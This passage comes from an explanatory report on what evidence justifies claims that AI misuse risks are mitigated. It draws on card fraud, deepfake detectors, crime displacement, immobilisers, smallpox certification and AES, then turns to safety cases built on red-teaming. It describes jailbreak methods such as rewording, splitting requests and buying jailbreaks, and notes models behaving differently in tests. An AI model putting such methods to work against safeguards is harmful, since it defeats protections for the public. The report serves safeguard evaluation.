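British banks moved to chip and PIN cards about 20 years ago. One of their main reasons was to stop criminals from copying a card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card. Credit Connect's *Chip and PIN hits 20 year milestone* says "it worked" and reports that losses to counterfeit cards have fallen by 95% since then. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body, also attributes the decline in counterfeit fraud since 2008 to chips in the UK and their spread to other countries.

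But a chip protects a purchase only if the buyer has to present the card. To buy something online or by phone, a thief needs only the card's details. Remote purchase fraud now accounts for 71% of losses on UK cards. The table, based on UK Finance's figures, shows how fraud more broadly has changed since 2016.

| Measure | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card losses | £36.9m | £4.7m | −87% |
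| Remote purchase losses | £432.3m | £423.5m | −2% |
| All card fraud losses | £618.1m | £594.9m | −4% |
| Cards defrauded | 1.82m | 3.78m | +107% |
| Card fraud prevented | £986.0m | £1,333.3m | +35% |
| Ratio of fraud to card turnover | 0.084 | 0.057 | −32% |

Success depends on which row is used to measure it. If we look only at counterfeit cards, the problem seems almost solved. Total losses have hardly changed, but people spend more on cards than they used to, so fraud per pound spent has fallen by about a third. However, fraud now affects more than twice as many cards each year.

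Dividing losses by the sum of losses and prevented fraud gives a rough equivalent of an attack success rate, the share of attempted card fraud, by value, that succeeded. It fell from about 39% in 2016 to 31% in 2025. A bank could truthfully report a decade of improvement on that measure, even though the number of cards defrauded doubled, because criminals made many more attempts for smaller amounts.

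These numbers don't prove that chips pushed criminals online. Shopping was moving online anyway, and remote fraud would probably have grown with it. The table also starts a decade after the new cards arrived, when remote fraud already made up most of the losses. The evidence for displacement between countries is better. UK Finance says that criminals typically use counterfeit British cards in countries abroad that haven't adopted chip and PIN, and that this became harder as more countries adopted it.

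Banks then added protection for online purchases, including one-time passcodes sent to the customer. Criminals responded by tricking customers into revealing the codes. The added protection seems to have been worthwhile, since the average loss per case of remote fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million over the same period.

Some criminals avoid the card system and persuade victims to send the money themselves. Losses to this "authorised" fraud rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025, while losses to unauthorised fraud of all kinds fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million. Total losses rose by about 6%.

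Authorised fraud has changed in a similar way. In some scams, a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, for example by sending a house buyer false bank details for their solicitor. These scams made up over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 and under a quarter in 2025. Banks can help prevent them by checking that the account name matches the one the customer expects. That check is little use against investment and romance scams, in which the victim pays the person they meant to pay. Losses to both reached record levels in 2025.

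There are two reasons to be careful with this trend. Victims of investment scams may take years to realise they were deceived, so some losses recorded in 2025 come from older frauds. UK Finance also wants technology companies to pay more towards preventing fraud, which gives it a reason to emphasise scams that start online.

Card fraud is a good model for what happens when a safeguard blocks one route and attackers have several others, but banks have two advantages over AI developers. First, customers notice missing money and report it, so banks eventually learn about many of the attacks they failed to stop. A developer rarely finds out whether a harmful answer led to harm. Second, a card's chip is difficult to copy, and counterfeit fraud has stayed low for years, whereas a model may answer a request it previously refused if an attacker rewords it.

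### Deepfake detection contests

Of the five cases, deepfake detection is technically the closest to misuse testing. Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings generated or altered with AI to look or sound real. Detectors are usually trained classifiers, like many of the filters that protect language models, and researchers compare them on fixed collections of real and fake examples.

In 2019, Facebook and several partners launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge. VentureBeat reported the result in June 2020 under the headline *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy*. The best score on the public test was 82.56%. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) also gave the results of a hidden test, on which a different model came first with 65.18%. None of the 2,114 participants reached 70% on the hidden test. A reader of the headline could easily have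 thought that someone had declared success, but the organisers called deepfake detection "still very much an unsolved problem".

The public test had 4,000 ten-second clips, all made for the contest from footage of paid actors (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*). The hidden test had 10,000 clips, half made for the contest with new actors and half taken from the internet. It also included some unfamiliar distortions, such as a filter that puts a dog's face over the person's.

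The contest ranked entries by log loss, which takes into account how confident a detector is. If *yᵢ* is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real video, and *pᵢ* is the detector's estimate of the probability that video *i* is fake, the log loss over *N* videos is

−(1/*N*) Σ [*yᵢ* ln *pᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) ln(1 − *pᵢ*)].

Lower scores are better, and a detector that gives a probability of 50% every time scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The winning model scored 0.198 on the half of the hidden test made for the contest, but 0.661 on the half taken from the internet, which is barely better than the constant guess.

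The winning model did well on actors it had never seen, so it hadn't just memorised the ones it trained on. It had learned to recognise fakes made with the organisers' methods, and much of what it learned didn't transfer to videos from elsewhere. Log loss may exaggerate this failure because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. On the internet videos, the best models reached an AUC of 0.734, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

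Dolhansky and colleagues found that models that did well on contest clips also tended to do well on real videos, and they saw this as evidence that the dataset was useful for training detectors. Meta focused more on the changes at the top of the rankings, where the five winners had placed 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard. The two observations are compatible, because a benchmark can separate good detectors from bad ones and still give a misleading idea of how well the good ones work.

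The gap remained four years later. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected material from 88 websites, in 52 languages, that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. They tested nine freely available detectors on it, three for each medium, and compared the average AUCs with those on the datasets from the detectors' original papers.

| Medium | Original datasets | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
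|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Detectors that had been almost perfect now performed close to chance, partly because the fakes were newer. Two of the video detectors were about 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, the technology behind generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Training them on part of the new collection shrank the gap to about 5%. Background music also made the audio detectors much more likely to miss a fake, even after retraining.

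The new test was also probably harder than a random sample of online media, because people often submitted items when they couldn't tell whether they were real. Commercial detectors did better, and the best reached 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure may be too high because the team sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake.

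Some of the apparent failure came from how researchers had set up the detectors. Chandra and colleagues had retrained three image detectors on their data and got accuracies between 61% and 69%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned one of the three approaches more carefully and reached 81%, about the same as the best commercial product. A lower score therefore doesn't always mean that forgeries have improved. But 81% is still well below the original near-perfect results, and political deepfakes have also been hard to detect. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media. The best academic and government detectors had AUCs of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. Paid tools generally did better.

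Contest organisers might be able to solve the problem by keeping their tests secret. In *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), teams could submit only once to the public test, and the organisers then ran the top entries on a second, secret set. The rankings barely changed, so the teams probably hadn't tuned their models to the public test.

Keeping a test secret addresses gaming, but a detector can also score well by picking up an irrelevant difference between the real and fake examples. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an analysis which found that differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a test with millions of images. A secret test with the same flaw would still produce inflated scores. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) describes benchmark scores that keep rising without a matching improvement on deepfakes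 in circulation, and cites work that attributes much of the apparent progress to such shortcuts.

Even a detector that works may address the wrong threat. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 438 research papers and found that 71% of the 389 that addressed a specific threat were about fake videos of public figures. Ten of the 13 most widely cited benchmarks had the same focus. None of the 13 covered sexual images that people make of classmates or colleagues without their consent, and none tested detection during a live call.

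Meanwhile, harm was growing in those areas. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call on which every other participant was fake. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. By contrast, Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decisively changed the result of a national election in 2024. Journalists and ordinary users, rather than automated detectors, exposed most of the political fakes.

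Raza argues for a change in research priorities, and the paper's harm figures come from organisations that count different things in different ways. The mismatch is still too large to dismiss. New tools made other crimes easier, while the benchmarks still tested for the threat that researchers had worried about in 2018. This isn't displacement in the usual sense, because nothing suggests that criminals turned to voice cloning after detectors stopped their fake videos of politicians. Misuse benchmarks can go out of date in the same way, even if no attacker has responded to them.

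Deepfake detection is an imperfect comparison for AI misuse because a detector usually analyzes only a finished file, sometimes after thousands of people have shared it, while an AI developer can intervene earlier by refusing the request or closing the account. Deepfakes are easier to label, though. Whether software altered a video is a question of fact, even if it is sometimes hard to answer, while whether an answer about chemistry is harmful can depend on who asked and why.

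The deepfake results may also understate what a determined attacker could do. The fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 came from ordinary circulation, and many of their makers probably never thought about detectors. Someone trying to evade them could start with basic file edits, which Lin and colleagues found weakened many detectors, especially on video.

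## When has measured success held even though attackers could adapt?

Volkswagen's software and the Tet offensive are famous because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often attackers find another way. Criminologists have tried to measure this directly, because critics of crime prevention often claim that blocking a crime in one place only displaces it to another. Most of the evidence contradicts that claim, but it is weakest for the kinds of displacement that matter most for AI.

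### How often crime moves

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Displacement appeared in 26% of the evaluations' 574 observations about side effects. In 27%, crime also fell in places, or against targets, that the project hadn't covered, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This may happen because offenders don't know where the new measures end, or because they decide that looking for another opportunity isn't worth the effort.

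The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, breaks down 572 of the observations by type.

| What could change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for changes of place. In the other 300 observations, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Those 300 are the better comparison for AI misuse, because someone misusing AI is more likely to change tactics or switch to another model than to move somewhere else. Even there, most showed no displacement. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the size of the effects. In those, when crime moved to a nearby area, the amount that moved was usually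 smaller than the amount prevented.

The percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the original studies had designs too weak to support a confident answer.

### How researchers measure displacement, and how they miss it

Researchers usually count crimes before and after a project in three areas: the treated area *A*, a surrounding buffer *B*, and a similar control area *C* that shows what would have happened anyway. One common measure, the weighted displacement quotient, is

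(*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) ÷ (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀),

where 0 means before and 1 means after. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area, rise from 80 to 90 in the buffer, and stay at 200 in the control area. The quotient is 0.05 ÷ (−0.20), or −0.25. The negative sign indicates displacement, and the number means that a quarter of the benefit was lost to the buffer. If burglaries had fallen in the buffer as well, the quotient would have been positive.

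The answer depends on where researchers draw the buffer. If it is too small, they miss offenders who travel further, and if it is too large, unrelated crimes hide a real increase. Offenders may also move to another police force's area or switch to something harder to detect, such as internet fraud. Many evaluations end too soon to detect a slow change. In one scheme that blocked access to the backs of houses, burglars began using the front more often only after a delay, although burglary in the area still fell substantially.

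An AI developer that counts misuse only on its own service measures the treated area but not the buffer, which would include rival services and models that people run on their own computers.

### Later reviews and an experiment in Bogotá

Reviews since 2009 have mostly supported Guerette and Bowers' findings. In *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) found that focused policing was at least as likely to help surrounding areas as to push crime into them. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), which covered 43 studies of interventions in larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

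*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a more recent review from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives a higher figure. It covers studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some sign of it. Of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion, 30 (91%) found it. Each study is counted as a whole, so a study that checked for displacement several times and found it once is among the 38. The diffusion rate may also be too high, since researchers could be more likely to report on diffusion when they have seen some.

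CREST found few studies of changes in tactics or targets. In one of these rarer cases, after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by sharing information and access cards. The tighter security made people with legitimate access more valuable to traffickers, much as bans on AI accounts give attackers a reason to use stolen keys.

The strongest evidence against the optimistic view comes from a 2016 experiment in Bogotá, where the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, extra city services, both or neither. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) report in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* that the direct effects were modest and uncertain, and that crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets. They could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2–3%. Homicides and rapes may have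 fallen by about 5% across the city, but the evidence was not conclusive.

Blattman and colleagues suggest that offenders with a lasting motive are more likely to move than people who act in passion. If so, fraud and extortion with AI would be more like Bogotá's property crime. A refusal might do more good when someone in a rage asks a chatbot how to hurt a former partner, because the anger may pass before they try anything else.

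To adapt, offenders need both a motive and an alternative they know how to use. In interviews from the 1980s, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity after being thwarted. Finding another house and learning its risks takes far more effort than trying another jailbreak prompt.

### Car immobilisers

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without its key, which prevents hot-wiring. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used Dutch records from 1995 to 2008 to measure the immobiliser's effect on theft.

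Newer cars differ from older ones in many ways, so a simple comparison would be misleading. But the device became standard in different models in different years between 1995 and 1998, which let van Ours and Vollaard separate its effect from that of a car's age. Their basic equation for 24 models is

ln *y* = β × *I* + α_year + α_age + α_model + α_cohort + ε.

Here *y* is the theft rate, and *I* is the share of cars with the immobiliser as standard. The α terms allow for differences between calendar years, ages, models and years of manufacture, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

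Van Ours and Vollaard estimated β at −0.72, which they describe as a 72% lower risk of theft. Part of that gap came from thieves switching to older cars, whose risk rose by about 26% once protected versions were on sale, though this estimate is imprecise. After allowing for this switching, they put the net reduction at 46%.

Coefficients in a logarithmic equation approximate percentage changes only when the changes are small. The exact conversion, *e*^β − 1, changes the 72% reduction to 51%, the 26% rise to 30%, and the net 46% reduction to 37%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40%. It calculates that fitting 34 cars, at €50 each, prevents one theft. That is €1,700 per theft prevented, far less than a typical theft costs society.

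The benefit also lasted. Thieves could still steal the key or take the car away on a truck, but both were slower and riskier than hot-wiring. They needed about ten years to learn to reprogram the electronics. Motorcycle theft was falling throughout the period, so there is no sign that thieves switched to motorcycles in large numbers. Van Ours and Vollaard didn't investigate other crimes.

Owners of expensive cars benefited least. The estimated effect was about −0.7 for the two cheapest groups of cars, about −0.3 for mid-range ones, and −0.16 for executive cars, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Police investigators also said the device deterred joyriders more than professionals who stole cars to sell. AI safeguards could likewise greatly reduce casual misuse but have little effect on the people who do the most damage.

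### How the world certified that smallpox was gone

In May 1980, the World Health Assembly accepted that smallpox had been eradicated. Health officials had to be sure, because countries were going to stop vaccinating. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in the World Health Organization (WHO) history *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, explains that a country couldn't be certified free of smallpox just because no cases had reached its officials.

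It first had to go at least two years without a known case while still looking for cases. The two-year period was somewhat arbitrary, but evidence supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers had found outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped. Nobody had found one after anything close to two years.

Mobile teams searched the places where a missed case was most likely, such as remote areas, border regions and villages with recent outbreaks. In Indonesia, the chiefs of tens of thousands of villages signed statements that they had searched and found nothing, and anyone who reported a case could claim a reward. Countries that offered rewards had to report whether the public knew about them.

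In western Africa, teams also examined children's faces for the scars that severe smallpox leaves. Some children had caught the disease when it was still common, so supervisors had reason to doubt the work of a team that found no scars. The age of the youngest scarred child helped show when the disease was last present. A company that reports no misuse would be more convincing if it could show that its monitoring catches misuse known to be there.

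Independent commissions then checked each country's evidence. The first, for South America, was a poor model because it examined the records superficially and its chairman was a senior health official from Brazil, the main country under review. For Indonesia, WHO invited members from Australia and Malaysia, which would be at risk if the disease was still there. One member had heard rumours of cases in Sumatra, and another thought there were almost certainly cases in the slums of Jakarta. WHO welcomed their doubts because sceptics who changed their minds would be more persuasive. Commission members could go anywhere and question anyone. A separate global commission made the final judgement so that WHO wasn't certifying its own success.

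The biology of smallpox made all this possible. The virus had no animal host, and people who carried it without symptoms were rare and didn't spread it. Eradicating yellow fever had also been a goal, but it became untenable in the 1930s when scientists realised that animals carried the virus. Smallpox also had to keep infecting new people to survive, so a long period without cases during a thorough search was strong evidence that it had gone.

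Smallpox could evolve, but it couldn't learn where the teams were searching, hide for two years and then return. People, however, can keep even a visible disease out of the records. WHO didn't learn until 1984 about outbreaks in China in the mid-1960s, caused by practitioners who deliberately infected people with smallpox as a form of inoculation. The outbreaks had ended long before, so they didn't undermine the certificate.

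### How cryptographers come to trust a cipher

Cryptographers face opponents who plan. In 1997, NIST invited proposals for a new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), to protect data with a secret key. It accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and published their designs for anyone to attack. Cryptographers found a weakness in one, Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and a winner, the Belgian design Rijndael, in 2000.

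Nobody has proved that AES is secure. People trust it because skilled attackers with full knowledge of the design have tried to break it for more than 25 years, and because its security goal is precise. An attacker who doesn't know the key, but can choose messages and see them encrypted, shouldn't be able to find the key with much less work than trying every possibility. Experts can check a claimed attack against that standard, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful, as they might in an AI misuse test.

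A cipher can also weaken gradually, which gives its users some warning. In 2011, Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published an attack on AES with a 128-bit key. It takes about 2¹²⁶·¹ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, roughly a quarter of the work. At a trillion steps a second, the attack would still take about three billion billion years.

Open competition doesn't always work so well. SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, reached the fourth round of a later NIST competition in July 2022, more than a decade after cryptographers proposed the idea behind it. Within weeks, Castryck and Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Attackers can also get around a cipher without breaking it. The mathematical goal for AES didn't cover timing, and in 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server by measuring how long it took to encrypt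 messages.

### What the successes had in common

| Condition | Immobilisers | Smallpox | AES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes are blocked or costly | Mostly, as owners scrap older cars | Yes, no animal host | Not for the whole system |
| Someone watches the outcome itself | Yes, through theft records | Yes, through active searches | No, a secret break could go unnoticed |
| The goal is narrow | Yes, fewer stolen cars | Yes, no naturally occurring cases | Yes, a precise mathematical task |
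| The claim follows a long search | Yes, 14 years of data | Yes, at least two years per country | Yes, years of open attack |

AES fails the second condition because a spy agency that broke it would have good reason to keep that secret. Users rely instead on its precise goal and the long public search for ways to break it. A success therefore doesn't have to meet every condition, but when one is weak, the others matter more.

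AI misuse partly meets the condition on substitutes. Attackers lose time, money or quality when they switch, and the weaker models that Brown and colleagues tested couldn't answer hard biology questions by themselves. An attacker building a biological weapon also needs materials and laboratory skill, which a different prompt can't supply. But the immobiliser law covered every manufacturer, while FAR.AI's tests showed that some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others, so a fraudster can pick the least protected one. Old cars also wear out, whereas a downloaded model keeps working and the next one is usually better. The condition therefore mostly fails for fraud, but it may hold for tasks that only the best-guarded models can do, until other models catch up.

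Whether anyone can observe the outcome also depends on the crime. Reports of fraud and extortion can show whether total harm is falling, even if nobody knows which criminals used AI. Such counts are almost useless for rare catastrophes. If AI-assisted biological attacks occurred at random once every 50 years on average, there would be a 96% chance of seeing none in any two-year period. If safeguards failed and the rate doubled, the chance would still be 92%. A period without attacks is also weaker evidence than a period without smallpox cases, because smallpox had to keep spreading to survive, while a person planning an attack can wait.

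Some AI safeguards have a narrow goal. A program that checks replies for one known password can succeed or fail as clearly as a cipher, and CaMeL's guarantee that outside text can't add steps to an agent's plan is almost as precise. "Don't help anyone cause harm" is far less precise, because whether an answer does harm can depend on who asked and what else they have asked. Developers can choose a narrower goal, such as refusing to give complete instructions for a listed weapon. The resulting claim is easier to test but covers less of what an attacker could do, just as the security claim for AES didn't cover the timing information that Bernstein's attack used.

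People have been trying to jailbreak chatbots since chatbots became popular, and contests now attract hundreds of skilled attackers. If a safeguard stayed the same and remained hard to break while thousands of people attacked it for years, that would be meaningful evidence of its security. But developers replace their models and filters every few months, so much of the earlier search no longer applies, whereas the AES encryption standard has hardly changed since 2000. Developers also keep many details of their filters secret, which hinders attackers but means fewer outsiders can look for weaknesses. Attackers are improving too, since they can use each new model to search for better attacks, as Google DeepMind's team did with Gemini 4 Argon.

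## What evidence would justify saying that a misuse risk is mitigated?

AI developers make most of their safety claims in system cards, which they publish with new models, and in safety frameworks, which set out in advance how much risk they will accept. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests reading safety results the way scientists read a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support.

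### What developers claim now

xAI, which develops Grok, relied on a fixed test in the risk management framework it published in August 2025. Its standard for releasing a system was that the system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Meeting that standard supports the claim that a system passed the test and, if the queries include jailbreaks, the claim that it resists those jailbreaks. It supports very little about attackers. At a rate of exactly 1 in 20, someone whose attempts succeeded or failed independently would have a better-than-even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts. When FAR.AI searched for attacks on a later model, Grok 4.5, it put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58.

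Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2, its threshold for helping people develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked through research scenarios with the model and submitted reports, none of which scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

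Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold. Without a number fixed in advance, a company can find each model only slightly more capable than the last and never have to act. A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report.

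The exercise measured what the model can do, not how well its safeguards work. Evidence about capability is enough to show that a risk is mitigated if the model is too weak to help an attacker, but fewer models are now that weak. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company said "we cannot make that same assurance" about its current models, and it has given them stronger safeguards.

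*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In an inability case, the argument is that the model lacks dangerous skills. In a control case, the argument is that the model has those skills but safeguards keep attackers from using them. A misuse benchmark mostly provides evidence for a control case, which needs much more evidence than a refusal rate.

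### UK AISI's five steps

UK AISI's guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, divides the work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A usage rule such as "no malicious cyberattacks" becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent people from using the model for them. Developers should also say which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some block harmful behaviour by the system, some control who can use it, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
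3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can include red-teaming, automated attacks and tests on existing datasets. Outsiders should collect the evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that worked at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and share the reasoning with outsiders who can criticise it.

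A fixed benchmark is one acceptable type of evidence in this process. But a developer can't use it to decide which attackers matter or when to test again, so a developer who has only a benchmark score hasn't done most of the process.

### From red-teaming to a level of risk

A developer following the five steps must still work out how much risk remains after red-teamers have spent, say, a month attacking a system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives one way to do this, using an imaginary developer that wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

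Experts first build a threat model, in which they identify the route by which the assistant could add the most harm and describe who would take it. In the example, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the project. The experts then write a set of requests that represent the help this person would need.

Red-teamers try to get those requests answered. They can reword or split up the requests, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks. The developer pays them for success, and they own no shares in the company because a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards). A curve for each red-teamer then shows the total number of requests they got answered against the hours they worked.

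Banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt their search, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds that delay to the red team's recorded time for each ban the red team would have received.

The developer also needs estimates of how many people will try and how long they will persist. With *a* attempts a year and *D* the average damage from a success, the expected damage is

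*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who spends time *t* will succeed. To find the assistant's uplift, the developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant, then takes the difference.

Safeguards affect the result by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker can make use of *Q* answers a week, so that *r* answers take *r*/*Q* weeks from an unguarded model. If getting those answers past the safeguards takes an extra *E*(*r*) weeks, then

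*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*).

In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Some will have given up by then.

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below its threshold. After release, red-teamers keep looking for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets where attackers might find them. If risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

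Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In the simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to complete their projects, so a one-month response was quick enough.

The argument also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives a reason to check this, although it is about models' own misbehaviour, not misuse. OpenAI found that some models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore more useful for comparing models' safety than for predicting how often a model would fail.

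### A worked example

In this invented example, 200 people a year attempt a harmful project that requires answers to 50 technical questions. Anyone who completes the work has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $10 million in damage. The work takes 40 weeks without AI and 10 weeks with an unguarded assistant. Red-teamers find that getting all 50 answers past the safeguards adds 20 weeks, so the work takes 30 weeks with a guarded assistant.

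Most attackers will give up before then. Assume that the share willing to spend at least *W* weeks is *e*^(−*W*/8), which means that they are willing to spend eight weeks on average. The expected damage each year is then

200 × 5% × $10 million × *e*^(−*W*/8) = $100 million × *e*^(−*W*/8).

That comes to $0.7 million without AI, $28.7 million with an unguarded assistant and $2.4 million with the guarded one. The guarded assistant therefore adds about $1.7 million a year. If the developer has set a limit of $5 million, the assistant passes. The table shows what happens if one input is wrong.

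| Change | Damage added per year |
|---|---|
| None | $1.7 million |
| Twice as many attackers | $3.4 million |
| Twice the damage per success | $3.4 million |
| Attackers twice as patient | $7.1 million |
| Safeguards add 10 weeks instead of 20 | $7.5 million |
| A published jailbreak reduces the delay to 1 week | $24.6 million |

Errors in estimating the number of attackers or the damage change the result in proportion. Errors in estimating attackers' patience or the delay have a larger effect because they change how many attackers keep going to the end. The size of this effect depends partly on the formula for patience, but delay will matter a lot whenever only a small share of attackers would keep going for that long.

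A fixed benchmark could give the same score in every row of the table because its attack success rate isn't one of the inputs. The score would need to predict the delay, which depends on attacks that people invent after the test.

The example also gives the developer a deadline for repairs. If a published jailbreak works for a share *x* of the year, the average damage added is

$1.7 million × (1 − *x*) + $24.6 million × *x*,

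which stays below $5 million only if *x* is below about 14.5%, or seven and a half weeks. If two such jailbreaks appear in a year, the developer has less than four weeks to fix each one.

The real deadline might be shorter, because an attacker who expected a repair could ask all 50 questions in an afternoon and keep the answers. Clymer and colleagues assume instead that attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

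This kind of argument works best for slow projects. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. The fraudster from earlier needs only one good scam letter, so even a same-day repair may come too late. To claim that the fraud risk is low, the company would have to rely more on safeguards outside the model, such as banks stopping payments.

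Threats with many possible routes are also hard to assess, because the experts can't write a set of requests that represents every route. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards, such as ones close to legitimate work. If red-teamers fail at those, they will probably fail at harder ones too. Kumar and Maple's results with GitHub Copilot are a reason to be careful with that inference, since the same requests almost always failed in the chat window but always succeeded inside a software project.

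### What should accompany a claim

A reader can judge a claim that a risk is mitigated only if the developer says what the claim covers and when it stops applying. A useful statement for the invented assistant might contain the following.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A novice with less than $30,000 |
| Methods covered | Single messages, conversations and split requests, but not stolen accounts |
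| Effort spent | 12 paid red-teamers and 3,000 hours |
| Version | The model, filters and settings in use on 1 March |
| Expiry | 1 September, or earlier if a listed event occurs |
| Incidents | Misuse detected, and the share of planted attacks that monitoring caught |
| Response time | The longest delay in the past year between learning of a new method and blocking it |

Test results for one product may not apply to another, even when both use the same model. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A red-team result for Fable could therefore greatly understate the misuse risk from Mythos. Results also depend on the testers' set-up. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to match their set-up to the claim they want to make, because a model that can save its progress and retry failed steps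 may finish tasks it would otherwise never complete.

A statement of effort should include how skilled the attackers were as well as how long they worked. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that would match or outdo all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters. In October, the company announced that it had met this goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

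If the system is as good as Anthropic says, the company can rerun a strong search whenever it changes a filter, which it couldn't easily do with hundreds of people. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Outperforming bounty hunters also doesn't show that the system is as good as a state agency's team.

#### When a claim should expire

A developer can estimate how long a result will remain valid from how often new attacks appear. If working jailbreaks arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance that none has appeared after *t* years is

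*e*^(−λ*t*).

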